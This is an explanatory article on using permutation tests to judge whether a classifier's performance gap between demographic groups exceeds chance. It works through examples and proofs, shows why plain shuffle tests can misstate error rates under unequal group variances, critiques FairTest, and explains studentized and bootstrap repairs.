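# Randomization tests for differences in classifier performance between demographic groups

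## How does shuffling group labels test a performance gap?

An auditor can use a randomization test to judge whether a gap in classifier performance between two demographic groups is larger than chance would plausibly produce. A classifier sorts cases into classes, usually two, such as patients who have a disease and patients who do not. Auditors commonly measure how well a classifier works for each group separately, and they almost always find some difference. Suppose a screening system misses 12% of the sick patients in one group and 17% in another. The gap could reflect a real defect, or it could come from a handful of unlucky cases, since the test data contains a limited number of sick patients from each group.

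The auditor randomly shuffles the group labels among the records, recomputes the performance gap, and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any connection between group and performance, so the recomputed gaps show how large a gap chance alone can produce in data of this size and makeup. If the real gap is larger than nearly all of them, chance is a poor explanation for it.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, treat fairness auditing in general as hypothesis testing, and DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, developed a shuffling test for any metric. Auditors still use shuffling tests. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, uses 5,000 shuffles per comparison, while *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, uses 200.

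### The classifier, the records and the metrics

The classifier has finished training, and the audit does not change it. The auditor has held-out test records, which were not used in training. Each record describes one person and includes a true label (positive, say "has the disease", or negative), a group label, and the classifier's output. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), the output is a score R, and the prediction is positive when R reaches a threshold τ. The auditor does not need to see inside the system. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), for instance, assumes access only to a holdout set of records drawn independently from one population.

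The test needs results that are close to independent across people, which is why the classifier should be fixed and the records held out. Each prediction then depends only on that person's own data, so independent people give independent results. A classifier trained on the test records would produce outputs that each depend on all of those records.

Once the threshold is set, every record falls into one of four cells. A record with a positive true label is a true positive (TP) if its prediction is positive and a false negative (FN) if its prediction is negative. A record with a negative true label is a false positive (FP) if its prediction is positive and a true negative (TN) if its prediction is negative. The usual metrics in the table, except the last, are ratios of these counts.

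| Metric | Definition | Records in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | everyone |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | everyone |
| True positive rate (recall, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | positive true label |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | positive true label |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | negative true label |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | positive prediction |
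| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | chance that a random positive record scores higher than a random negative one | all pairs of one positive and one negative record |

The true positive rate and the false negative rate add up to one, so a gap between groups in one is the same size in the other, with the opposite sign. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold and measures how well the scores rank people. The fairness literature calls equal true and false positive rates across groups "equalized odds" and equal precision "predictive parity" (Pfohl et al.).

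A group's false negative rate is calculated only from the records of people who have the disease, so the number of those records determines how noisy the rate is. If a group has 1,000 test records and 40 are from people with the disease, its false negative rate is based on 40 records.

The metric gap is the difference between the two groups on the auditor's chosen metric, for example the false negative rate in group B minus the false negative rate in group A.

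### What a test decides

A hypothesis test starts from the null hypothesis that there is no effect. The auditor then computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, and the auditor rejects the hypothesis when p is at or below a level α chosen beforehand, conventionally 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the classifier is fair, because it is calculated assuming the null hypothesis is true.

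A test's type I error rate is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. (Some textbooks call this the "false positive rate", which in an audit can be confused with the classifier metric of that name.) An auditor can also fail to reject the null hypothesis when there is a real gap. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when a gap of a given size exists. With few records, the power can be very low, and then a failure to reject is only weak evidence that there is no gap. *KAISEN* therefore flags groups below a minimum size and does not test them.

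A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α for every α. An exact test gives valid p-values at any sample size. Many familiar tests give p-values that are only approximately valid, and the approximation improves as the sample grows.

### The procedure

1. Choose a test statistic, a single number that grows as the evidence for a gap grows. The metric gap itself will do if only a gap in one direction matters. Its absolute value serves if a gap in either direction would count. The auditor has to make this choice before looking at the results.
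2. Compute the statistic on the real data.
3. Shuffle the group labels among the records. Each record keeps its true label and its prediction, and only the group label moves. The group sizes stay the same, so if 300 records belonged to group A before the shuffle, 300 belong to it afterwards.
4. Recompute the statistic with the shuffled labels.
5. Go through all possible shuffles, or a large random sample of them. The resulting values form the permutation distribution.
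6. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles, with the real arrangement among them, whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

The auditor shuffles the group labels without rerunning the classifier. Even if the classifier takes group membership as an input, its predictions stay fixed, because the shuffle tests whether the recorded outcomes would look any different if the group labels were assigned to other people.

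### Ten people

Suppose ten people have the disease, five from group A and five from group B. The classifier detects all five in group A and misses four of the five in group B. The false negative rates are 0/5 and 4/5, so the gap is 0.8.

Suppose the classifier misses sick people in both groups at the same unknown rate, q. Any particular placement of four misses among ten people then has probability q⁴(1 − q)⁶. This probability is the same for every placement, so given four misses in total, all 210 ways to choose which people were missed are equally likely. That result doesn't depend on q, so the auditor can do the test without knowing the classifier's true miss rate.

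Sorting the 210 placements by how many misses land in group B gives the whole permutation distribution.

| Misses in group B | Misses in group A | Gap (B minus A) | Placements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 50 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 | 3 | −0.4 | 50 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 4 | −0.8 | 5 | 2.4% |

Only 5 of the 210 placements put all four misses in group B. If an auditor had decided beforehand to test whether group B fares worse, the one-sided p-value is 5/210 = 0.024. If the auditor was testing for a difference in either direction, the five placements that put all four misses in group A also count, and the two-sided p-value is 10/210 = 0.048. Both p-values are below 0.05.

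The calculation above shuffles the misses, but shuffling the group labels instead, as the procedure does, gives the same answer. There are 252 ways to assign five "group B" labels to ten people. Six of these give a label to all four missed people, since the fifth label can go to any of the other six people, so the probability is again 6/252, or 0.024.

The table also shows how coarse the test is with so few people. If one of the four misses had fallen in group A, the one-sided p-value would have been 55/210 = 0.26, and no value between 0.024 and 0.26 is possible with four misses. If the classifier had missed three people in group B and nobody else, the p-value would have been 10/120 = 0.083, so a gap of 60 percentage points would not have been significant at the 5% level.

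### Tea, Englishmen and Frenchmen

In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher described an experiment with a colleague who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who was only guessing would pick the right four with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) adds that if Fisher had required only three correct cups out of four, a guesser would have passed with probability 17/70, or about 24%. This calculation and the example of the ten people both use what statisticians now call Fisher's exact test.

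A year later Fisher discussed a case closer to an audit, in which someone measures the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, computes the difference in average height, and recomputes it for every way of reassigning the 200 measurements between the two groups. According to Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, E. J. G. Pitman developed the idea further in papers of 1937 and 1938, and Wassily Hoeffding and others later gave it a general mathematical foundation.

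The two examples are justified differently, and statisticians have argued about what to call them. In the tea experiment, Fisher physically randomized the order, and that alone justifies the calculation. Nobody is randomly assigned to be English or French, so the heights example assumes that the measurements are random draws from their populations. Hemerik and Goeman therefore reserve "randomization test" for experiments like the tea one and "permutation test" for comparisons like the heights one. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) distinguishes the terms slightly differently, treating randomization as the physical basis of the inference and permutation as a step in the algorithm. Ritzwoller and colleagues use "randomization test" as the broad term, with the shuffling of labels as a special case.

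In a fairness audit, as in a comparison of Englishmen and Frenchmen, the groups are not randomly assigned treatments, so the test's validity depends on an assumption about the records.

### Why the guarantee holds

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that reassigning the group labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. This holds if the records are independent of each other and the two groups have the same distribution of true labels and predictions. Under exchangeability the test is exact. The proof is short and goes back to Hoeffding in 1952, and the version below slightly simplifies one given by Ritzwoller and colleagues.

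Let X be the data set, M the number of possible shuffles (including the one that changes nothing), and gX the data after shuffle g. The test rejects at level α when at most a share α of the M shuffled statistics are at least as large as the statistic for X. Let φ(X) equal 1 if the test rejects and 0 otherwise.

Start with any fixed data set x and imagine running the test on each of its M shuffled versions. Shuffling an already shuffled data set only produces another shuffle of x, so all M versions share one and the same list of M statistics. They differ only in which entry of the list plays the part of the "real" value. At most Mα entries can lie in the top share α of their own list. Hence

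Σ φ(gx) ≤ Mα, summing over all M shuffles g.

This is true of every data set, so it remains true on average over random data X:

Σ E[φ(gX)] ≤ Mα.

Under exchangeability, gX has the same distribution as X, so each of the M terms on the left equals E[φ(X)], the type I error rate. Therefore M · E[φ(X)] ≤ Mα, and the type I error rate is at most α.

This argument does not assume a normal distribution, a large sample, or a particular form of statistic. It applies to AUC and precision as well as to a plain proportion, even with only ten people. This is much of the method's appeal for audits, where the metric may have an awkward distribution and one of the groups is often small.

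The type I error rate can fall below the chosen level when several shuffles tie, which happens constantly with yes/no outcomes. In the example of the ten people, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects only when all four misses land in group B, so given four misses its actual type I error rate is 2.4%. Hoeffding's original version removes the shortfall by deciding borderline cases at random. For the two-sided test, it would reject a gap of 0.4 with probability 0.005, which brings the total to exactly 5%. Few auditors would want to explain a randomly decided result to the people affected by the system, so the usual practice is to accept a slightly cautious test.

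The proof uses the fact that a shuffle of a shuffle is again one of the permitted shuffles. This rules out some tempting shortcuts, such as discarding shuffles that resemble the real arrangement on the theory that they are uninformative. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) shows with four random numbers how such selection goes wrong. The statistic is the sum of the first two numbers, and the only arrangements allowed are the original and two others, both of which swap the first pair with the second pair. Whenever the first pair has the larger sum, the original arrangement has the largest statistic and p = 1/3. By symmetry that happens half the time, but a valid p-value can be 1/3 or less at most a third of the time.

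### Sampling the shuffles

With ten people one can list every arrangement. With 100 people in each group there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to hand out the labels, and no computer will go through them. The statistician Meyer Dwass proposed in 1957 to draw shuffles at random instead, and this is what practically all software does. If B is the number of random shuffles (a count, nothing to do with group B), the p-value is

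p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme as the real data) / (B + 1).

The ones added in the formula count the real arrangement of labels, which is itself one of the possible assignments. In the example of the ten people, it is one of the five placements in the top row of the table. Leaving it out makes the test faulty.

Under the null hypothesis, the real data set is just one more random arrangement of the labels, so the real gap is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 real and shuffled gaps, apart from ties. The chance that it is among the top j is therefore at most j/(B + 1), which is the fraction the formula gives. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves that this guarantee holds for any number of shuffles. Even with only 19 shuffles, a test that rejects only when the real gap is larger than all 19 shuffled gaps is valid at the 5% level.

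Without the added ones, the p-value is an estimate of what a complete enumeration would have given. The estimate is sometimes too low by chance, which raises the type I error rate. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that for a statistic without ties the uncorrected version has an error rate of (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and α = 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended rate. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, and for a single comparison the difference hardly matters.

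This correction matters a great deal when there are many comparisons, because an uncorrected p-value can be exactly zero, and adjusting for multiple testing leaves a zero unchanged. In Phipson and Smyth's genomics example, which tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would have p = 0 even if none had any effect.

With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* uses 200 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005. It reports results at that value as "p < 0.005", since no shuffle reached the observed statistic. More shuffles lower this minimum, and audits that compare many groups may need a very large number.

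More shuffles also make the result steadier. Suppose an auditor ran the two-sided test for the ten people with 999 random shuffles instead of the full list. On average, about 48 shuffles would match the real gap, for a p-value near 0.049. But the count has a standard deviation of almost 7, so two auditors with the same data could easily get 0.042 and 0.056 and reach opposite conclusions at the 0.05 threshold. With 99,999 shuffles, the standard deviation of the p-value drops below 0.001. A result close to the threshold is therefore a reason to run more shuffles, or to enumerate them all if the sample is small. The auditor should choose the number in advance and not keep adding shuffles until the answer looks right.

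The final line of the algorithm published by DiCiccio and colleagues returns the number of shuffles whose statistic falls below the real one. This number is not a p-value, so the formula above is the one to implement.

### Two null hypotheses

The proof assumed that the tested data have the same distribution in both groups. Statisticians call this assumption the sharp null, or sometimes the strong null. An auditor usually wants to test only whether the chosen metric is equal in both groups. This is the equal-metric null, which statisticians call the weak null. The sharp null implies the equal-metric null, but the metric can be equal even when the distributions differ.

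Suppose a screening classifier is tested on 1,000 records from each of two groups, and the results match the populations exactly. In group A, 500 people have the disease and the classifier misses 50 of them. In group B, 100 people have the disease and it misses 10. The false negative rate is 10% in both groups, so the equal-metric null is true for this metric. The sharp null is false because half of group A has the disease and only a tenth of group B does.

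This distinction did not arise in the example of the ten people, because everyone had the disease and only whether the classifier missed them could vary. The rate of a yes/no outcome determines its whole distribution, so for independent records, the hypothesis of equal rates is the same as the hypothesis of equal distributions. Most audits include people with and without the condition, and often scores as well as decisions. The groups can differ in any of these while the metric under test is equal across groups.

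The shuffle test is guaranteed to have exactly the right error rate only under the sharp null, meaning that the two groups' distributions are identical. If the distributions share only a parameter such as the mean, the error rate can be wrong even in large samples (Chung and Romano, 2013, *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*).

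## Why can the test reject a classifier that is equally accurate for both groups?

DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a classifier with a 10% false negative rate in each of two groups of 200 records. The records are 80% positive in one group and 20% positive in the other. A test at the 5% level should reject the null hypothesis of equal false negative rates in about 5% of such audits, but the shuffle test rejected it in 12.16% of them.

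All of those rejections are false alarms about the false negative rate. Running more shuffles would not remove them, because the shuffled data sets differ from the real one in a way that affects how much the gap varies.

### Where the extra rejections come from

Call the group with 80% positive records group A and the other group B. Group A has about 160 positive records and group B about 40. A miss rate q estimated from k people has variance q(1 − q)/k, and here q(1 − q) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance of the gap between the two groups is therefore

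0.09/160 + 0.09/40 = 0.0028,

which gives a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Most of that noise comes from group B, with its 40 people.

Now shuffle the group labels. The 400 records include about 200 positive ones, and a random shuffle spreads them roughly evenly, so each shuffled group has about 100. The variance of the shuffled gap is

0.09/100 + 0.09/100 = 0.0018,

and its standard deviation is 4.2 points. The real audit compares one fairly precise rate with one very noisy rate, while nearly every shuffle compares two rates of middling precision. The permutation distribution is too narrow as a result.

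Statisticians usually multiply these variances by the total number of records so that they approach fixed values as the sample grows. With 400 records, the scaled variances are 1.125 for the real gap and 0.72 for the shuffled gap, so the standard deviation of the real gap is √(1.125/0.72) = 1.25 times that of the shuffled gap.

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the gap is more than about 1.96 standard deviations from zero. The shuffle test uses the shuffled standard deviation, so it rejects at a gap of about 8.3 points instead of 10.4. That cutoff is 1.96/1.25 = 1.57 true standard deviations from zero, and a normally distributed gap would exceed it in either direction 11.7% of the time. The simulated rate of 12.16% is close to this prediction. An exact match is unlikely because the classifier misses only about four people in group B, and a normal curve only roughly describes such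 a small count.

### The mixture

The same reasoning applies to metrics in general. Each shuffled group is a random sample from the pooled records, so it contains members of both real groups, roughly in proportion to the groups' sizes. It therefore looks like a sample from a mixture of the two populations.

Ritzwoller and colleagues explain the shape of the permutation distribution as follows. Shuffling discards the original labels, so the distribution depends only on the pooled records. A pool of records from two different populations looks much like a pool in which every record came from the mixture of the two. If every record had come from the mixture, the sharp null would be true and the permutation distribution would match the real variation of the statistic. The shuffles therefore show how much the gap would vary if both groups were drawn from the mixture, whatever the groups' actual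 distributions.

A shuffled group does not behave exactly like a random sample from the mixture. In the example, a random sample of 200 records from the mixture would contain 100 from group A on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A shuffled group also averages 100, but the standard deviation is only 5 because the pool has exactly 200 records from each group. Most of the technical work in Chung and Romano's proof goes into showing that this difference stops mattering as the sample grows.

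Their Theorem 2.1 gives the two variances. Let N be the total number of records and w the share of them that come from group A. The test statistic is √N times the metric gap. The theorem covers any metric whose estimate behaves, in large samples, like an average with one contribution from each record. Write σ²_A for the variance of that contribution in group A, σ²_B for its variance in group B, and σ²_mix for its variance when the records come from the mixture. As both groups grow, the permutation distribution approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

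σ²_mix / (w(1 − w)).

If the metric is equal in both groups, the real statistic also approaches a normal distribution with mean zero, but its variance is

σ²_A / w + σ²_B / (1 − w).

In general these are different numbers. The test is right in large samples only when they agree.

Records with a negative true label contribute nothing to the false negative rate, and the variance of a record's contribution is q(1 − q) divided by the share of positive records. This variance is 0.09/0.8 = 0.1125 for group A, 0.09/0.2 = 0.45 for group B and 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 for the mixture, which is half positive. With w = 0.5, the first formula gives 0.18/0.25 = 0.72 and the second gives 0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125, as before.

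### When equal group sizes help

The simplest metrics are plain averages over all of a group's records, such as the average size of a prediction error. If the two averages are equal, the variance of the mixture is just the weighted average of the two variances, wσ²_A + (1 − w)σ²_B. Putting this into the first formula gives a permutation variance of

σ²_A / (1 − w) + σ²_B / w.

This is the true variance with the weights swapped, so each group's variance is divided by the other group's share of the records. Chung and Romano note that the two formulas agree in only two cases, when the groups are the same size or when their variances are equal.

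If the smaller group has the larger variance, the shuffles understate the noise and the test rejects too often. Ritzwoller and colleagues show this using the log earnings of 50,742 people from a United States survey of March 2009. They shifted men's and women's earnings so that both averages were exactly zero, making the hypothesis of equal averages true, and then drew 2,000 samples of 100 people for each mix of men and women. Men's earnings had the larger variance, 0.531 against 0.392. The plain shuffle test rejected too often, and it did worse when the researchers cut the women's variance to a third. With 20 men and 80 women in that second setting, the rejection rate calculated from the formulas was about 18%.

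Accuracy is also an average over all records, but it doesn't have this problem because each record is either classified correctly or not. If two groups have the same rate of a yes/no outcome, they have the same distribution of outcomes and therefore the same variance. This also holds for the selection rate. An accuracy test will therefore reject a classifier with the same accuracy for both groups only as often as it should. A test of another metric can still reject that classifier too often, even if the groups are equal on that metric.

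### Why equal group sizes did not help here

In the simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues, both groups had 200 records, yet the test rejected more than twice as often as it should. Equal group sizes make the shuffle test safe for averages over all records, but the false negative rate is an average over only the positive records, of which one group had about 160 and the other about 40. Chung and Romano show that a shuffle test on the difference in medians also generally rejects at the wrong rate, whatever the group sizes, unless the two distributions have the same density at the median.

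If both groups have the same false negative rate, the formulas for that rate simplify. The ratio of the true variance to the permutation variance is then the square of the pooled share of positive records, divided by the product of each group's share of positive records. In the simulation that is 0.5² / (0.8 × 0.2) = 1.5625, or 1.25². The ratio doesn't depend on the false negative rate or the number of records, so a larger audit with the same proportions would have the same problem.

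The rule also implies that the error can go in either direction. In the table below, group A is 80% positive, group B is 20% positive, their miss rates are equal, and only the group sizes change. The rejection rates come from the normal approximation.

| Records, A / B | Real positives, A / B | Typical positives after a shuffle, A / B | True standard deviation ÷ shuffled | Rejection rate at the 5% level |
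|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 2,700 | 240 / 540 | 78 / 702 | 0.65 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 / 2,000 | 800 / 400 | 400 / 800 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,200 / 300 | 750 / 750 | 1.25 | 11.7% |
| 2,700 / 300 | 2,160 / 60 | 1,998 / 222 | 1.85 | 29% |

In the second row, the test is correct only by coincidence, because shuffling produces the same two denominators, 800 and 400, but swapped. An auditor usually cannot choose group sizes to make this happen.

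In the first row, the test almost never raises a false alarm, but it also misses real gaps. Suppose the classifier in that row misses 16% of the positive records in group A and 10% in group B. The shuffle test would find this gap significant about 28% of the time, compared with about 60% for a test that used the correct standard deviation. A developer could therefore sincerely report "no significant difference" and be wrong, and the mistake would harm people in group A.

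Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test's rejection rate for a true hypothesis of equal averages can come arbitrarily close to 100% when one group has very few records and a large variance and the other has many records and hardly any variance.

The sharp null is false in all of these examples, because the groups differ in how many people have the condition, so rejecting it is correct. But that is of little use to an auditor who reports a significant gap in false negative rates, because the auditor is making a claim about those rates. The test is also poor at detecting other differences between the groups. Chung and Romano point out that a test based on the difference in averages has no power to detect other differences between distributions. An auditor who wanted to know whether the groups had different shares of positive records would compare those shares directly.

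The two usual fixes are to divide the gap by its standard error in every shuffle and to shuffle only among records with the same true label.

### Naming the wrong group

After a significant result, most auditors use the sign of the observed gap to say which group the classifier serves worse. A directional error, also called a Type III error, happens when the test rejects but the observed gap has the wrong sign, so the audit names the better-served group as the disadvantaged one.

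A two-sided test that works properly has only a small risk of a directional error, which means concluding that the classifier performs better for the wrong group. When the two groups' metrics are almost equal, a 5% test rejects about 5% of the time, with roughly half of those rejections in each direction, so the chance of a directional error is at most about 2.5%. If the test actually rejects 29% of the time, the same reasoning gives about 14%. Chung and Romano argue by continuity that if the rejection rate is too high when the metrics are exactly equal, it must still be too high when they differ by a tiny amount, and then rejections in one of the two directions are wrong.

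For example, suppose that in the last row of the table the classifier misses 10% of the positive records in group A and 9% in group B. Group B has only about 60 positive records, so its observed miss rate will often be well above 9% by chance. The shuffle test would declare group B significantly worse served in more than 8% of such audits, even though it is slightly better off. With the correct standard deviation, this would happen in a little over 1%.

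Getting the direction of a difference wrong may be more serious for an audit than a false alarm about two equal groups. A false alarm wastes effort, but a directional error could lead a developer to adjust the classifier in favor of the group that was already doing better. Directional errors are also the more realistic concern, since two groups' error rates are hardly ever exactly equal. Ritzwoller and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who argued in 1991 that any two effects differ in some decimal place, and that the first question should be whether the data can show the direction of the difference.

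### The same fault in an auditing tool

DiCiccio and colleagues found a related problem in FairTest, an existing tool for finding bias in software. Its permutation test rejected the hypothesis of no correlation 75.1% of the time on data where the correlation was zero. In another case, where the two variables depended on each other, it rejected only 0.99% of the time. Rejecting at random 5% of the time would have produced fewer errors in both cases.

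*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that searches for "unwarranted associations", which are statistically significant associations between a protected attribute, such as race or age, and a program's output, within some meaningful set of users and without an acceptable explanation. The tool's measure of association depends on the type of data. When both quantities are numbers, such as a patient's age and the size of a prediction error, it uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line. The paper notes that zero correlation does not imply independence and that the tool does not aim to verify independence. The null hypothesis is no association, which for this metric means zero correlation.

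For small sets of users, FairTest computes its p-value by shuffling the ages among the users. This breaks every connection between age and error, including any that a correlation cannot detect. Age and error are therefore independent in the shuffled data, while the null hypothesis is only that they are uncorrelated. The sharp null and the equal-metric null differ in much the same way.

The consequences were worked out by DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests for Correlation and Regression Coefficients*. Take n pairs of measurements and multiply the sample correlation by √n. In large samples, the shuffled version has variance 1. If the true correlation is zero, the real version has variance

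τ² = E[(X − μ_X)²(Y − μ_Y)²] / (σ²_X σ²_Y),

where μ and σ² are the means and variances of the two variables. This equals 1 when X and Y are independent. It is larger than 1 when unusual values of X tend to come with unusual values of Y, in either direction. Suppose a program's errors average zero at every age but are much more scattered among the very young and the very old. Age and error are then uncorrelated, yet τ² is above 1 and the shuffle test rejects too often. If unusual values of one variable tend to come with ordinary values of the other, τ² is below 1 and the test rejects too rarely. DiCiccio and Romano prove that τ² can be anything from zero to infinity.

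So both FairTest results are possible. In a large sample tested at the 5% level, the rejection rate is 75.1% when the true standard deviation is about six times the shuffled one. If the correlation is zero, the rate falls to 1% when the true standard deviation is about three quarters of the shuffled one.

DiCiccio and Romano also ran simulations in which the correlation was always zero, with 1,000 data sets for each setting and a 5% level. In one setting, X was the sum and Y the difference of two independent variables that often take extreme values. The shuffle test's rejection rate rose from 10% with 10 pairs to 29% with 200, and the formula gives a limit of about 72%. In another setting, the points lay on a circle, so X almost determines Y although the correlation is zero, and the test rejected between 0.2% and 2% of the time at every sample size. For counts of sheep and cattle on 19 large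 Australian farms, the shuffle test gave a p-value of 0.039 for the correlation, while a normal approximation that estimated τ² from the data gave 0.168.

The criticism casts doubt only on FairTest's p-values for correlations in small sets of users. When the protected attribute and the output each have only two values, the shuffle test is exact, as it is for accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues report no false discoveries in a benchmark of this kind, with yes/no outputs and two income levels, so that benchmark could not have revealed the problem. The tool also used faster approximations for large sets of users and kept shuffling mainly for sets of 1,000 or fewer. One of the paper's examples, an audit of a movie recommender with 6,040 users, measured association by correlation and often relied on shuffling or the bootstrap for its smaller groups.

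## How does dividing by the standard error repair the test?

In the simulation with two groups of 200 records, the plain shuffle test rejected a classifier with equal false negative rates 12.16% of the time. DiCiccio and colleagues also ran a studentized version, which divides every gap, real or shuffled, by an estimate of its own standard error, the standard deviation the gap would have over repeated audits. That version rejected 4.86% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

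### Measuring the gap against its own noise

For the false negative rate the estimate is simple. Let q̂_A and q̂_B be the observed miss rates and n⁺_A and n⁺_B the numbers of positive records in the two groups. The studentized gap is

t = (q̂_B − q̂_A) / √( q̂_A(1 − q̂_A)/n⁺_A + q̂_B(1 − q̂_B)/n⁺_B ).

Suppose an audit with the same group sizes finds 16 misses among 160 positive records in group A and 8 among 40 in group B. The miss rates are 10% and 20%. The 10-point gap has an estimated standard error of 6.8 points, so t is about 1.5. In a typical shuffle, each group has about 100 positive records, and the standard error is only about 4.6 points. A shuffled gap of 10 points would therefore have a t of about 2.2 and count as more extreme than the real 10-point gap.

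The normal approximation gives this audit a p-value of about 0.03 with the plain test and about 0.14 with the studentized test. The plain test treats a 10-point gap as equally unlikely whether it comes from 40 people or 100.

The auditor has to recompute the standard error in every shuffle. Dividing all the gaps by the standard error from the real data, 6.8 points, would not change their order, so the p-value would stay the same.

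### The theorem

Chung and Romano proved the general result, which is Theorem 2.2 of their paper. It keeps the setting and symbols of Theorem 2.1 and adds one requirement. The auditor needs an estimate σ̂² of the variance of a record's contribution, and this estimate must approach the right value in group A, in group B and in the mixture of the two. The studentized statistic is then

S = √N × gap / √( σ̂²_A/w + σ̂²_B/(1 − w) ).

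The theorem states that the permutation distribution of S approaches the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the metric is equal in both groups, the real S approaches the same distribution.

The simulation illustrates the idea of the proof. The scaled variance was 1.125 for the real gap and 0.72 for the shuffled gap. In the real data, the quantity under the square root estimates 1.125. In a shuffled data set, both groups look like samples from the mixture, so the same formula estimates σ²_mix/w + σ²_mix/(1 − w) = σ²_mix/(w(1 − w)), which is 0.72. Each gap is therefore divided by its own standard deviation, and both results have variance 1.

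A statistic is pivotal if its distribution under the null hypothesis is the same whatever population the data come from. Ritzwoller and colleagues use this idea to explain why the repair works. Shuffling the group labels gives the distribution a statistic would have if both groups came from the mixture. This is the wrong population for the plain gap, whose distribution depends on the population. A pivotal statistic has the same null distribution under the mixture as under the true populations, so shuffling gives the correct distribution. S is pivotal only in the limit, so the repair relies on large samples.

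The studentized test is still exact under the sharp null at any sample size, because Hoeffding's proof works for any statistic computed from the data, including S. Under the equal-metric null, its type I error rate approaches α as the groups grow.

If the metrics differ, the permutation distribution of S still approaches the standard normal as the samples grow, while the observed S grows without limit, so the power approaches 1. Chung and Romano also show that, for small gaps in large samples, shuffling has the same power as comparing S with a fixed normal cutoff. Shuffling therefore makes the test exact under the sharp null without reducing its power in large samples, though it takes more computing time.

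Chung and Romano credit the idea to Georg Neuhaus, who noticed in 1993 that proper studentizing could repair a permutation test for survival data with incomplete follow-up, and to Arnold Janssen, who proved the result for differences in means in 1997. Chung and Romano extended it to nearly any metric with a normal limit.

Tests for gaps in accuracy or selection rate don't need the repair because they already have the right error rate. The same is true of tests for differences in averages between groups of equal size. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (2026), on paired experiments in which some units lose their partners, describes studentizing as the standard remedy, then shows that its own estimator works without it because the groups are equal in size. An auditor can still studentize an accuracy gap without making the test invalid, because the two null hypotheses are the same for a yes/no outcome.

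### The AUC gap

AUC needs a different standard error because it is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative record. Each positive record is paired with every negative record, so the pairs are far from independent.

The usual estimate comes from a 1988 paper by Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson. It gives every record a score of its own. For positive record i, let Vᵢ be the share of the group's negative records that it outranks. For negative record j, let Wⱼ be the share of the positive records that outrank it. Ties count as one half. The average of the V values and the average of the W values both equal the group's AUC. With n⁺ positive and n⁻ negative records, the estimated variance is

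D = s²_V / n⁺ + s²_W / n⁻,

where s²_V and s²_W are the ordinary sample variances of the V and W values. The first term covers the luck of which positive records entered the test data, and the second does the same for the negative ones.

For example, a group with positive scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and negative scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has V values of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 and W values of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. Both sets average 0.75, which is the AUC. The variance of the AUC is 0.0625/3 + 0.1019/4 = 0.046, so its standard error is 0.22. Treating the 12 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.125, a little over half as large.

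Since the two groups contain different people, their variances add, and the studentized gap is

t = (AUC_A − AUC_B) / √(D_A + D_B).

*Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses the same form for two independent samples, but replaces DeLong's variance with jackknife and bootstrap variances because survey records carry unequal weights. Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022) point out in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* that DeLong's variance estimate is identical to the one Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel derived in 2000 for comparing two samples, so software for the Brunner-Munzel test already computes it.

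### An algorithm for any metric

Precision, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) and many custom metrics have awkward variance formulas or none. DiCiccio and colleagues therefore estimate the standard error with the bootstrap, which only requires computing the metric on resampled data. A corrected version of the procedure follows.

1. Compute the metric in each group and take the gap.
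2. Draw a new sample from group A's records with replacement, as large as group A, and recompute the metric. Repeat this a few hundred times and call the variance of the results v_A. Do the same in group B to get v_B.
3. Compute t = gap / √(v_A + v_B).
4. Shuffle the group labels and repeat steps 1 to 3 on the shuffled data, with fresh bootstrap samples.
5. Carry out step 4 B times.
6. For a two-sided test, report p = (1 + number of shuffles with |t| at least as large as the real |t|) / (B + 1).

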